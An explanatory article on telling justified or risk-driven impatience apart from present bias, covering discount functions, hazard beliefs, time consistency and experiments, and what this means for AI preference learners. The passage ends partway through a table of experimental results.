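# Telling justified impatience from present bias when learning a person's preferences

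## Two explanations of impatience, and the terms needed to compare them

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as spending money now or saving it for retirement. People often choose a smaller reward soon over a larger one later. Economists and psychologists say that people discount the future, meaning that a reward counts for less the longer the wait for it. This description leaves open why the reward counts for less. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will happen, and "time preference" only for preferring satisfaction sooner simply because it is sooner.

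Two reasons for impatience are easy to mistake for each other. A person may doubt that the later reward will come, or may have present bias, which is extra weight on the immediate present, enough to make them abandon their own earlier plan. Both ideas appear in the work of the Scottish economist John Rae, whose 1834 book Frederick and colleagues treat as the start of the subject. Rae thought that sailors and soldiers spend freely because their lives are dangerous, and he described, as a separate cause, the passion that a pleasure arouses when it is within reach.

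### One choice, four explanations

Suppose a person takes $60 today rather than $80 in ten days. Assume for simplicity that the person's satisfaction from money is proportional to the amount. The choice shows that the person values $80 in ten days at less than $60 today. At least four explanations fit, and under each the later payment is worth $40 to the person today.

| Explanation | Why $80 in ten days is worth $40 today | What a helper would do |
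|---|---|---|
| Accurate doubt | The payment has a 50% chance of arriving, and the person knows it | Respect the choice |
| Mistaken doubt | The person believes the chance is 50%, but the payment is nearly certain | Correct the belief |
| Present bias | The person trusts the payment but gives it half weight because it is not immediate; a month ahead, the same person would have planned to wait | Offer support for the longer plan |
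| Steep, steady taste | The person trusts the payment and halves the value of any reward for every ten days of waiting, however far off it is | Leave the choice alone |

The wrong kind of help can do harm. A device that locks people into waiting helps the present-biased person but costs the accurate doubter $20 on average, because it trades $60 for an even chance of $80. Assurances that the money is safe would help the mistaken doubter, deceive the accurate one and change nothing for the present-biased person. Neither accurate doubt nor a steady taste is a reason to override the person's choice, but they call for different offers. A bank guarantee on the $80 would persuade the accurate doubter to wait but would not change the choice of the person with a steady taste.

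Accurate and mistaken doubt both lead to risk-driven impatience, which is impatience that follows from what the person believes about the risk. Justified impatience is narrower because the person's own evidence must also support the belief, though the belief can still be false. If five of the last ten people who owed someone money never paid, that person has decent grounds for expecting a 50% chance of repayment from the next debtor. If this debtor is in fact scrupulous, the belief is wrong but the impatience is justified, and the person needs information about the debtor rather than a lecture on patience. Someone who gets the 50% figure from a horoscope may be right by luck, but their impatience is risk-driven without being justified.

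There are other possible explanations besides these four. The person may have rent due tomorrow, or may get much less satisfaction from the last $20 than from the first. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) adds the returns a person could earn by investing the earlier reward, and the income they miss while waiting. Ordinary investment is an unlikely motive here, because turning $60 into $80 in ten days requires a 33% return.

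### Three discount functions

A discount function D(t) gives the weight that a person puts on a reward delayed by t, with D(0) = 1. Three forms are most common in the literature.

- **Exponential:** D(t) = δᵗ, with δ between 0 and 1. Every unit of delay removes the same proportion of the value.
- **Hyperbolic:** D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0. The curve is steep at first and flatter later.
- **Beta-delta**, also called quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later t, with β below 1. Every delayed reward takes one extra cut, and discounting is exponential after that.

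All three can give a weight of one half at ten days. The table uses parameters that do this, with t in days and, for simplicity, δ = 1 in the beta-delta case.

| Delay | Exponential (δ = 0.933) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.1) | Beta-delta (β = 0.5, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 day | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10 days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 days | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 40 days | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

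The functions predict different choices once both rewards lie in the future. Suppose the choice is between $60 in 30 days and $80 in 40 days. The exponential discounter values these at $7.50 and $5 and still takes the sooner one. The hyperbolic discounter values them at $15 and $16, and the beta-delta discounter at $30 and $40, so both now prefer to wait. An exponential discounter can therefore be extremely impatient and never regret a plan, which is why Cheung (2024) stresses in *Time Preference* that impatience alone does not predict temptation or trouble with self-control.

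The four explanations fit the single choice equally well, but they are not equally likely beforehand. A β of 0.5 means stronger present bias than average. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) pooled 81 estimates from 62 papers and found an average β of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, such as food or effort. At 0.82, with no further discounting over ten days, the $80 would be worth about $66 and the person would wait. The estimates vary widely between studies, so a β of 0.5 remains possible for a given person.

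Even these averages may partly reflect participants' doubts about being paid. Experimenters usually tell participants to assume that delayed money will certainly arrive, but Frederick and colleagues question whether participants do, or even can, accept this. Cheung warns that researchers will overstate present bias if participants find the immediate payment more credible than the delayed one. Several experiments that controlled for trust in the experimenter and the trouble of collecting the money found no present bias for money. However, Cheung and colleagues still found some in the literature as a whole after correcting for selective reporting (β = 0.87). In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020) also conclude that choices between earlier and later money depend partly on factors other than time preference.

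Discounting this steeply at a constant rate is even stranger. Someone who halves the value of a reward for every ten days of delay would value $80 in a year at less than a millionth of a cent today. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended caring less about the future. He argued that as people change, their later selves become less connected to their present ones, and that it "cannot be irrational to care less" about a self that is less connected. But few people change much in ten days, so his argument does little to justify discounting by half over that time. A better reason for a helper to leave such a person alone is that they would make the same choice however far away both rewards were, so they have no longer-term plan for the helper to protect.

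### Naive and sophisticated planning

A discount function determines what a person wants at each moment, but their plans also depend on what they expect to want later, which the discount function does not determine. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym. Buying a membership lowers satisfaction by 1 now, exercising lowers it by 16 one step later, and the benefit raises it by 30 one step after that. The person multiplies satisfaction that is t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats staying home at 0. After the purchase, exercise is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home, worth 0, is now better.

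A naive person does not foresee this, so they buy the membership and never exercise, while a sophisticated person foresees it and does not buy. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. Naive and sophisticated people need different support. A sophisticated person who wants the $80 may ask someone in advance to remove the $60 option, and a helper can do that. A naive person sees no need for this, so Frederick and colleagues suggest educating them about loss of control or giving them incentives to use commitment devices. They also think most people fall between naive and sophisticated, but admit that the evidence is thin.

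### Hazard rates and survival functions

Describing doubt about a promise takes two further terms. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the promised reward is lost, given that it has not been lost yet. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the reward is still available after time t. If the hazard rate at time x is h(x), then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(x) dx).

*Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* uses this formula to build discount functions. If risk is a person's only reason to discount, their discount function equals the survival function, because a reward with a 50% chance of arriving is worth half as much as a sure one.

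With a constant hazard rate λ, the formula reduces to S(t) = e^(−λt). A 50% chance of survival to day ten gives λ = 0.069, or a loss of about 7% a day. This curve matches the exponential column in the table above exactly, so a person who faces a known, constant hazard has the same discount function as a person with a strong, constant preference for earlier rewards.

People seldom know the hazard rate. A hazard belief is a probability distribution over its possible values, which the person updates as promises are kept or broken. Averaging over these values produces a discount curve that falls quickly and then flattens. Story and colleagues show, following a 1998 result by Sozou, that one particular hazard belief yields exactly the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). Uncertainty about the hazard rate can therefore produce the same curve that researchers commonly take as a sign of present bias.

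### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Since the shape of the curve does not settle the matter, much depends on how choices behave when dates shift and time passes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that earlier work had tended to run together. Three questions are enough to illustrate them:

- A, asked on 1 March: $60 today, or $80 on 11 March?
- B, also asked on 1 March: $60 on 31 March, or $80 on 10 April?
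- C, asked on 31 March: $60 today, or $80 on 10 April?

Choices are stationary if adding the same delay to both rewards makes no difference, so that A and B get the same answer. They are time invariant if the calendar date of the choice makes no difference, so that A and C get the same answer. They are time consistent if the ranking of dated rewards does not change as time passes, so that B and C get the same answer. Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if A matches both B and C, then B matches C.

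The best-known evidence concerns only A and B. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) cites the psychologist George Ainslie's observation that most adults would rather have $50 immediately than $100 in two years, while almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. These answers violate stationarity, but they don't show anyone abandoning a plan, because people give both on the same day. Predicting that these people will switch to the $50 after four years requires assuming time invariance. Halevy notes that most of the literature made this assumption implicitly.

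Stationarity can also fail for harmless reasons. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Schwarz imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not wine two days running. This person had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows they will have some in nine days. They therefore want wine today but not in ten days. This breaks stationarity, yet when the tenth day comes they will still prefer not to have wine.

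Risk is another such reason, and Halevy names it as a possible source of choices that are non-stationary but time consistent. Skalse and Abate restate the classic result that only exponential discounting is time consistent. That result applies to a person who uses the same discount function on every date, so it does not cover someone whose discount function changes as evidence changes their belief about a hazard.

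Question C can also arise in two ways. The payer may return to the rewards promised on 1 March, which are a dated pair, meaning two rewards fixed to calendar dates and offered again as the dates approach. Or the payer may make a new offer on 31 March with the same delays as in A, which is a fresh pair. Halevy's definitions depend only on amounts and dates, so they don't distinguish between the two. A person worried about default may see them differently, because the older promise has already lasted thirty days.

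### What a preference learner does

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person values from choices or other behaviour. It might be a social network selecting posts, or an assistant deciding whether to encourage someone to wait for $80. The usual method starts with a model of how a person's values produce choices, then works backwards to the values that would have made the observed choices likely. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) calls this inverse planning; its machine-learning form is inverse reinforcement learning. The learner's conclusions depend heavily on the model. If the model treats every choice as optimal, the learner will conclude that a person who takes the $60 is better off with it, and an assistant built on that model would keep arranging early payments for someone who regrets each one.

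Most learners allow for error by adding random noise. In the widely used Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × value), where α sets how reliably the person picks the better one. Under this model, a person picks the worse of two options at most half the time. But a present-biased person might want the $80 on reflection and still take the $60 nine times in ten. No setting of α makes that pattern likely if the $80 is the better option, so the learner infers that the person prefers the $60. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

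The noise assumption is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering the assumed reliability of an answer wherever bias is likely. This gives suspect answers less weight but does not indicate the direction of the bias.

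A false belief misleads such a learner in a similar way, even when the person makes no error in choosing. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) argues that behaviour that looks irrational is often a rational decision given biased beliefs and limits such as imperfect memory. The mistaken doubter fits that description. A learner that doesn't model the person's beliefs would conclude that the person places little value on money in ten days, when in fact the person thinks the money is unlikely to arrive.

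## How beliefs about risk produce a discount curve

A preference learner can allow for a person's doubts only if it has a model of how doubts affect choices. The simplest model describes someone who has no time preference and is risk-neutral, so they value a 50% chance of $80 at $40. This person's discount function is the survival function. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the berries first, so the bird should discount them at the hazard rate of the crows' arrival.

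### A known, constant hazard

Suppose the person knows that the hazard rate is λ per day. If the promise still holds at time t, it fails during the next short interval Δ with a probability of about λΔ. The survival function therefore satisfies

S(t + Δ) ≈ S(t)(1 − λΔ).

As Δ approaches 0, this becomes S′(t) = −λS(t). Since S(0) = 1, the only solution is S(t) = e^(−λt). The discount function is therefore D(t) = δᵗ, with δ = e^(−λ). Here δ is the probability that a promise lasts one more day, not a preference for earlier rewards.

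At λ = 0.1, a promise has a 37% chance of lasting ten days and a 2% chance of lasting forty. The $80 in ten days is worth about $29 today, so the person takes the $60. They also take the sooner payment when the choice is between $60 in 30 days and $80 in 40, which they value at about $3.00 and $1.50. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that the exponential is the only memoryless survival function. However long a promise has lasted, its chance of lasting another ten days is the same, so the extra wait always reduces the value by the same proportion.

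### An unknown hazard

The derivation assumes that the person knows λ exactly. With an unfamiliar payer, λ might be close to zero or very high. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out what happens if the hazard rate is constant but the person does not know its value. Let f(λ) be the person's hazard belief. The chance of survival is then the average of the exponential curves for all possible hazard rates, each weighted by its probability:

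S(t) = ∫₀^∞ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ.

Sozou's best-known case uses an exponential distribution with mean k, f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low hazard rates are the most likely under this belief, but high ones remain possible. (The name refers to the shape of the belief, and the discounting that results is not exponential.) Substituting it into the integral gives

S(t) = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ

= (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−(1/k + t)λ) dλ

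= (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t)

= 1/(1 + kt).

The third line uses the fact that the integral of e^(−cλ) from zero to infinity is 1/c. The hyperbola's parameter k is therefore the average hazard rate the person expects at the outset.

With k = 0.1 per day, the chance of survival is 50% at ten days and 20% at forty. These probabilities are enough to explain the $60 choice without any present bias or preference for earlier rewards.

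The average hazard rate is 0.1 in both cases, yet the uncertain person expects ten times as many promises to survive forty days as the person who knows the rate, because promises with high hazard rates mostly fail early. A promise with a hazard rate of 0.2 has only a 0.03% chance of lasting forty days, while one with a rate of 0.01 has a 67% chance. Nearly all the promises that last that long are therefore relatively safe, so a further delay adds little risk.

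*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates Sozou's explanation of human discounting into two assumptions. The first is that people's subjective probability of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that they value the reward at its expected value, with no dislike of waiting and no nonlinear weighting of probabilities. Story and colleagues cite an experiment in which subjective probabilities did fall this way. That supports only the first assumption, because someone who doubts a promise can also dislike waiting.

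### Other beliefs and their curves

The averaging formula works for any belief about the hazard rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) matches three beliefs to their discount functions: a known rate, an exponential distribution and a uniform distribution. The table adds a fourth, the Gamma distribution with shape a, rate b and mean a/b. Each belief in the table has a mean of 0.1 per day.

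| Hazard belief | Discount function | Weight at 10 days | Weight at 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate λ = 0.1 | e^(−λt) | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Uniform from 0 to m = 0.2 | (1 − e^(−mt))/(mt) | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Gamma, a = 2 and b = 20 | (1 + t/b)^(−a) | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Exponential with mean k = 0.1 | 1/(1 + kt) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

All four curves start with the same slope, because the initial discount rate equals the average hazard. They flatten at different speeds, depending on how unsure the person is about the hazard.

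The Gamma distribution is useful because it covers the whole range between certainty and Sozou's case. When its shape parameter a is 1, it is the exponential distribution, and the discount function is the ordinary hyperbola. The standard deviation of the belief is its mean divided by √a, so a larger a describes a more confident person. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that as a grows without limit and the mean stays fixed, the curve approaches exponential discounting.

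### Learning from promises

A hazard belief also changes with experience. If a promise has lasted until time t, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hazard rate by e^(−λt), the chance that a promise with that rate would have lasted so long. A Gamma belief is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ), so the updated belief is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)λ).

This is another Gamma distribution, with the same shape a and rate b + t. As Schultheis and colleagues note, the expected hazard falls from a/b to a/(b + t). In the running example a = 1 and b = 10, so the expected hazard is 0.1 at the start, 0.05 after ten days and 0.025 after thirty.

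The person can anticipate this on the first day. Suppose the choice is between $60 in 30 days and $80 in 40, both from the same payer, whose default would cancel either payment. The choice matters only if the payer can still pay on day 30, and a payer who lasts that long is probably fairly reliable. The chance of lasting the next ten days is then S(40)/S(30) = 0.20/0.25 = 80%, compared with 50% for the first ten days. An 80% chance of $80 is worth $64, which is more than $60. The person therefore plans to wait in this case, while still taking $60 today over $80 in ten days. The person makes both choices on the first day, and the belief will have changed by day 30.

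If a payer's promises all have the same constant hazard rate and fail independently, each broken promise adds 1 to a and each day spent waiting on a promise adds 1 to b. Suppose two people start with a = 1 and b = 10, and each waits a total of 90 days on earlier promises from their own payer. Both now have b = 100, but the first saw no broken promises and still has a = 1, while the second saw four and has a = 5. For a new promise of $80 in ten days, their chances of payment are 91% and 62%, so they value it at about $73 and $50. The first person waits and the second takes the $60. They have the same tastes and started with the same belief, and the four broken promises justify the second person's impatience.

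The expected hazard can fall even if every promise becomes riskier with age. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that when people have constant time preference, their discount rate falls with delay exactly when the hazard rate they expect falls. He argues that this can happen with human mortality, even though the risk of death rises with age after childhood, because people do not know their own frailty, meaning their personal level of risk, and surviving is evidence of being less frail. In his model, the hazard is a person's frailty times e^(gt), which grows over time. If the belief about frailty is a Gamma distribution with rate parameter b, the expected hazard falls whenever g × b is below 1. With b = 10, the hazard of every promise could grow by 5% a day, and the expected hazard would still fall from 0.1 to about 0.07 after ten days and 0.05 after forty.

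Death is too rare to explain most impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality predicts discount rates one to two orders of magnitude below those observed in humans and animals. The gap is larger in the running example, where a reward loses half its value in ten days. That requires a constant hazard of about 25 per year, while Tannira and Bettencourt's life-table figures for death at age 65 are between 0.01 and 0.016 per year. Risk can explain the $60 choice only if the person doubts that this payer will pay. Halevy's model covers that case too, because he treats an uncertain lifetime as a metaphor for anything that can stop a planned reward from arriving, including a broken promise.

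### A chance that the promise is void

So far the risk has grown with the length of the wait. A person may instead suspect that a promise was never any good. Halevy describes a world with two types of promise, those that people keep and those that they don't. Let q be the probability that a delayed promise is void from the start, and suppose that a promise that is not void faces a known hazard rate λ. An immediate payment carries neither risk. The discount function is then

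D(0) = 1, and D(t) = (1 − q)e^(−λt) for every later t.

With β = 1 − q and δ = e^(−λ), this is exactly the beta-delta formula. (Halevy's own example has a constant time preference where this one has a constant hazard, but the algebra is the same.)

The beta-delta person in the running example, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, could be someone who thinks that half of all delayed promises are worthless and the rest are safe. When both payments are in the future, this doubt halves the value of each, so the person waits for the larger one. In the studies that Cheung and colleagues pooled, the average β for money was 0.82, which would correspond to believing that a delayed payment has an 18% chance of being worthless. That would be a lot of doubt about a payment from an established university laboratory, but not about one from a stranger.

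This explanation requires the person to trust an immediate payment completely and, apart from the effect of δ, to consider a payment due tomorrow no safer than one due in forty days. A person might reason this way if they think the payer is a fraud. If they think the payer is honest but short of money, they would expect the risk to grow with the delay, which fits the hazard models better.

### When hazard and discounting give the same values

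The examples so far involve one reward at a time. Fedus and colleagues extend the argument to sequences of decisions, using the standard model of reinforcement learning. A policy in this model is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. They compare two worlds:

- In the safe world nothing ever goes wrong, but a reward at step t counts for only D(t) of its full amount.
- In the hazardous world every reward counts in full. At the start, chance sets a hazard rate λ according to the distribution f. The process then ends at each step with probability 1 − e^(−λ), and no rewards follow.

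In the hazardous world the chance of still being there at step t is e^(−λt) for a given λ. Averaged over f, this is ∫₀^∞ f(λ)e^(−λt) dλ. If D(t) equals this average, each reward makes the same contribution to the total in both worlds. In one world the factor D(t) is a weight, and in the other it is a probability. Adding up the rewards gives the equivalence result:

value of π with discounting D and no hazard = value of π with hazard belief f and no discounting, for every policy π.

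For example, a discount factor of 0.9 per step has the same effect as a 10% chance per step that everything ends. This holds for every policy, because the discount and the risk reduce each reward's expected value by the same factor. Policies therefore rank in the same order, and by the same margins, in both cases.

Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation called Pathworld, in which an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. They trained an agent with hyperbolic discounting in a safe version, then compared its value estimates with the true undiscounted values in a hazardous version. When k matched the true distribution of hazards, the mean squared error was 0.002. For agents with a single exponential discount factor, it was at least 0.566. Yet an exponential agent with a well-chosen factor of 0.975 still picked the best path, so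 an observer could not have told from its choice that its discount curve was wrong.

A doubter with no time preference and a trusting person who discounts along the same curve will choose alike from any set of plans that an observer offers them on the first day, so the observer can't tell them apart from those choices. Repeating the questions doesn't help, even if both people make random errors, because under the Boltzmann model the probability of each choice depends only on the values of the options, which are the same for both people.

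Mixtures of the two causes also fit. If a person has a constant rate of time preference ρ and also doubts the promise, then D(t) = e^(−ρt)S(t). Halevy points out that an outside observer sees only this product. If the person knows the hazard λ, the weight of one half at ten days requires only that ρ + λ = 0.069. The person could trust the promise completely (λ = 0), have no time preference (ρ = 0), or be anywhere in between.

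Simple interest is another alternative to present bias, and Story and colleagues show that it leads to the same hyperbola as risk. If a reward r taken now grows by kr each day, it becomes r(1 + kt) after t days, so a later reward is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its amount today. Tannira and Bettencourt make the broader point that slower growth in a reward has the same effect on choices as faster discounting. They predict, for example, that people will seem to discount food more steeply than money because food spoils, even if their attitude to waiting is the same for both.

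The equivalence has limits that matter for telling the explanations apart. It applies to values at the start, before the person has learned anything from a promise surviving. It also assumes that the hazard doesn't depend on what the person does. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that it may in practice, since some policies lead into more dangerous situations. If the person can choose between a reliable payer and an unreliable one, or can buy a guarantee, two rewards with the same delay can carry different risks. A discount function that depends only on delay cannot reproduce the doubter's choices between them.

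### Curves that belong to no one

Averaging over hazard rates has the same mathematical effect whether one person is unsure which rate applies or different people have different rates. Halevy's frailty model concerns one person's beliefs, but his closing remarks describe the same effect in unemployment data. The rate at which people leave unemployment appears to fall the longer a spell lasts. Labour economists have argued that this can happen even if no individual's chances get worse, because those who find work easily leave first and those who remain were always slower to find it.

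Discounting data can mislead in the same way. Suppose Ann knows she faces a constant hazard of 0.02 per day and Ben knows he faces one of 0.18. Both discount exponentially. The table shows what each of the four payments in the running example is worth today to Ann and to Ben.

| Payment | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 today | $60.00 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| $80 in 10 days | $65.50 | $13.20 | $39.40 |
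| $60 in 30 days | $32.90 | $0.27 | $16.60 |
| $80 in 40 days | $35.90 | $0.06 | $18.00 |

Ann prefers the $80 in both pairs and Ben prefers the $60 in both. Under their average weights, the $60 is worth more in the first pair and the $80 in the second, which is the reversal researchers associate with hyperbolic discounting. Those average weights, 0.49 at ten days and 0.23 at forty, are also close to the hyperbola with k = 0.1. A single curve fitted to the averages would therefore show a declining discount rate that neither Ann nor Ben has. Two people who trusted that they would be paid, and who had constant but different discount rates, would produce the same pattern, so a pooled curve is weak evidence of either present bias or uncertainty about hazards.

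A preference learner that fits one discount function to all its users' valuations would make this error. It might then offer commitment devices to Ann, who already waits, and to Ben, whose problem is that people don't pay him. Counting choices would avoid the error in this case, since one person in two waits in each pair. Fitting each person separately also removes the error, but it requires valuations at several delays from every user.

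## What each explanation predicts as time passes

Suppose two people both value a payment at delay t at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its amount. One is a hyperbolic discounter, who trusts the payer and applies the same curve anew from each date. The other is a hazard learner, who has no time preference but starts with Sozou's belief about the payer and updates it. They make the same choices on the first day, but may choose differently thirty days later because only the hazard learner treats the payer's survival as evidence.

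### The dated pair

On day 0 the payer offers a choice between $60 on day 30 and $80 on day 40. Both people value the $60 at $15 and the $80 at $16, so both plan to wait for the $80. The table shows how their valuations change as the dates approach, assuming the payer does not default.

| Day | Discounter: $60 | Discounter: $80 | Hazard learner: $60 | Hazard learner: $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15 | $16 | $15 | $16 |
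| 10 | $20 | $20 | $30 | $32 |
| 20 | $30 | $26.70 | $45 | $48 |
| 30 | $60 | $40 | $60 | $64 |

The discounter is indifferent on day 10 and prefers the $60 after that. The hazard learner keeps to the plan, because by day 30 the payer has an 80% chance of lasting another ten days.

The hazard learner's two values always have the ratio 15 to 16. If the payer has survived to day d, the learner divides both values by the same number, S(d), which leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio would stay constant under any hazard belief, not only the one that produces a hyperbola.

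The discounter's change of mind can cost them money. Suppose a naive discounter holds a promise of $60 on day 30. On day 0 they would pay up to $1 to exchange it for $80 on day 40, and on day 30 they would pay up to $20 to change back. They would end up with the original $60, minus the two fees.

### The fresh pair

Suppose that on day 0 the payer offers $60 today or $80 in ten days. Both people value the $80 at $40 and take the $60. On day 30 the payer, still solvent, again offers $60 immediately or $80 in ten days. The discounter still values the $80 at $40 and takes the $60. The hazard learner has lowered their estimate of the hazard since day 0, so they value the $80 at $64 and wait.

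| Person | $60 now or $80 in ten days, day 0 | Plan for days 30 and 40, day 0 | Dated pair, day 30 | Fresh pair, day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic or beta-delta discounter | $60 | $80 | $60 | $60 |
| Hazard learner | $60 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Steady taste, or known constant hazard | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The discounter is therefore time invariant but not time consistent, and the reverse is true of the hazard learner. Neither test can identify someone who already knows the hazard, because that person learns nothing from the payer's survival.

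A doubter can also learn too slowly for their choices to change. Suppose a more confident doubter's initial belief is a Gamma distribution with a = 5 and b = 50, which has the same average hazard of 0.1. This person values $80 in ten days at about $32 on day 0 and about $44 on day 30, so they take the $60 both times. Taking the early payment again when offered a new pair is therefore weak evidence of present bias.

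### When the tests work

Both tests detect doubt only indirectly, through what the person learns from seeing that the payer has survived. A doubter who never updates would still value $80 in ten days at $40 on day 30 and would switch exactly as the discounter does, so the tests could not tell them apart.

When the evidence arrives depends on the kind of doubt. A person who thinks that half of all promises are void and the rest are safe learns nothing from weeks of silence, and on day 29 still gives the promise a 50% chance of being kept. When the payer produces the $60 on day 30, the person concludes, as in Halevy's example, that the promise was genuine. The person then trusts the $80 completely, and so waits for it.

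The fresh pair also requires the hazard to belong to the payer. Suppose instead that each promise comes with a new hazard, as it might on a website that passes every order to a different seller. The new offer on day 30 is then as doubtful as the first one was, so the hazard learner values the $80 at $40 and takes the $60, as the discounter does. The dated pair still separates the two people, because that promise has lasted thirty days.

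Even the dated pair can mislead if one payment can fail without the other. Suppose the payments come from different payers with independent hazards. On day 30 the person learns that the $60 is ready but has heard nothing about the $80, which still has only a 20% chance of arriving. The expected value of the $80 payment is therefore $16, so even a person without present bias abandons the plan and takes the $60.

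### Can risk explain a broken plan?

The dated pair bears on an old objection to Sozou's account. Dasgupta and Maskin borrow an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. Supposedly, most people in February would choose seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but would rather put it off as 1 April approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model "predicts just the opposite", because the longer the task remains, the lower its expected hazard, so people should become more determined to do it early.

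The first half of the objection is right, but the second is too strong. A person who foresees what they will learn from survival keeps the same relative valuation throughout, as the hazard learner does in the table. The opposite reversal can occur only if the person doesn't foresee this. Suppose a person treats their best guess of the hazard as certain on every date. On day 0 the guess is 0.1, so they plan to take the $60, as they would if they knew the hazard was 0.1. By day 30 the guess has fallen to 0.025. The $80 is now worth about $62 to them, so they wait for it.

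Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, turns the objection into a general result. He assumes that an immediate reward is certain and that the chance of receiving a delayed one falls towards zero as the delay grows. On date d, a reward due at time t then arrives with probability S(t)/S(d). Let u be the satisfaction from a reward. A person who maximises expected utility compares

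u(x) × S(t)/S(d) with u(y) × S(s)/S(d),

where x arrives at time t and y at time s. Since S(d) divides both sides, it cannot affect which is larger, and the ranking is the same on every date. Saito concludes that attempts to explain dynamic inconsistency by combining a changing or unknown hazard with expected utility "cannot succeed".

Halevy had already shown in 2005 that a Bayesian with constant time preference keeps to their plans whatever the hazard. He presented this as a strength of the risk account, because it explains a falling discount rate without treating anyone as inconsistent. He and Saito agree on the mathematics but want to explain different things. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings in the literature: giving different answers to near and distant choices, and changing one's mind about a single choice as time passes. Sozou's model explains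 only the first, which is why a preference learner can use the dated pair to tell doubt from present bias.

Saito's result does not cover new pairs, because the ratio S(t)/S(d) describes a promise that already exists. Someone who takes the early payment from one unfamiliar payer after another may be a consistent doubter every time.

The result also depends on expected utility, which many people violate. One common violation is the certainty effect, a disproportionate attraction to a sure thing. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito prove in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (2020) that, with a constant hazard, a person shows present-biased reversals if and only if they show the certainty effect.

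For example, suppose a person has the hazard learner's probabilities but treats any chance short of certainty as 0.7 times its true size. On day 0 both payments are uncertain, and the person values them at 0.7 × 15 = $10.50 and 0.7 × 16 = $11.20, so they plan to wait. On day 30 the $60 is certain and counts in full, while the $80 is worth 0.7 × 64 = $44.80, so they take the $60. The factor of 0.7 has the same effect as β in the beta-delta model, even though this person has no time preference and updates correctly. Guaranteeing the $80 would persuade them to wait, but it would not persuade someone with a β of 0.7 or less.

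Some evidence suggests that certainty and immediacy are connected. Chakraborty and colleagues cite two experiments in which adding an explicit risk to immediate rewards almost eliminated present bias. However, Saito notes that participants in at least one of these, by Weber and Chapman, made all their choices at one time, so it did not test whether people keep to their plans.

Dasgupta and Maskin show that a dated reversal can also be rational when the arrival time is uncertain. Each day that passes without an early arrival makes one less likely, which lowers the value of the larger, later reward more than that of the smaller, earlier one.

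### Experiments that asked the same people twice

When Halevy wrote his 2005 paper, every experiment he knew of on falling discount rates had taken place at a single point in time. Ten years later he published an experiment in which people chose again at a later date. First-year economics students in Vancouver chose between an immediate $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, then made the same choices with both dates pushed back four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again between an immediate $100 and a larger amount after a week. The smallest delayed amount that a student accepted in each set of choices measured their impatience.

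The students knew they would choose twice, and a coin toss decided which answer counted for the later dates. This may have given them a reason to repeat their first answer as a hedge. Halevy therefore ran a second experiment with sessions five weeks apart. This time the students did not know what the second session would involve, and only their new answers counted for the later dates. The table shows the results for the $100 choices.

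| Pattern of answers | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) | Who would answer this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 35% | 37% | A person with a steady taste or a known, constant hazard |
| Both immediate choices the same, plan different | 10% | 10% | A discounter, if the plan is more patient |
| Plan kept, first immediate choice different | 13% | 5% | A hazard learner, if the plan is more patient |
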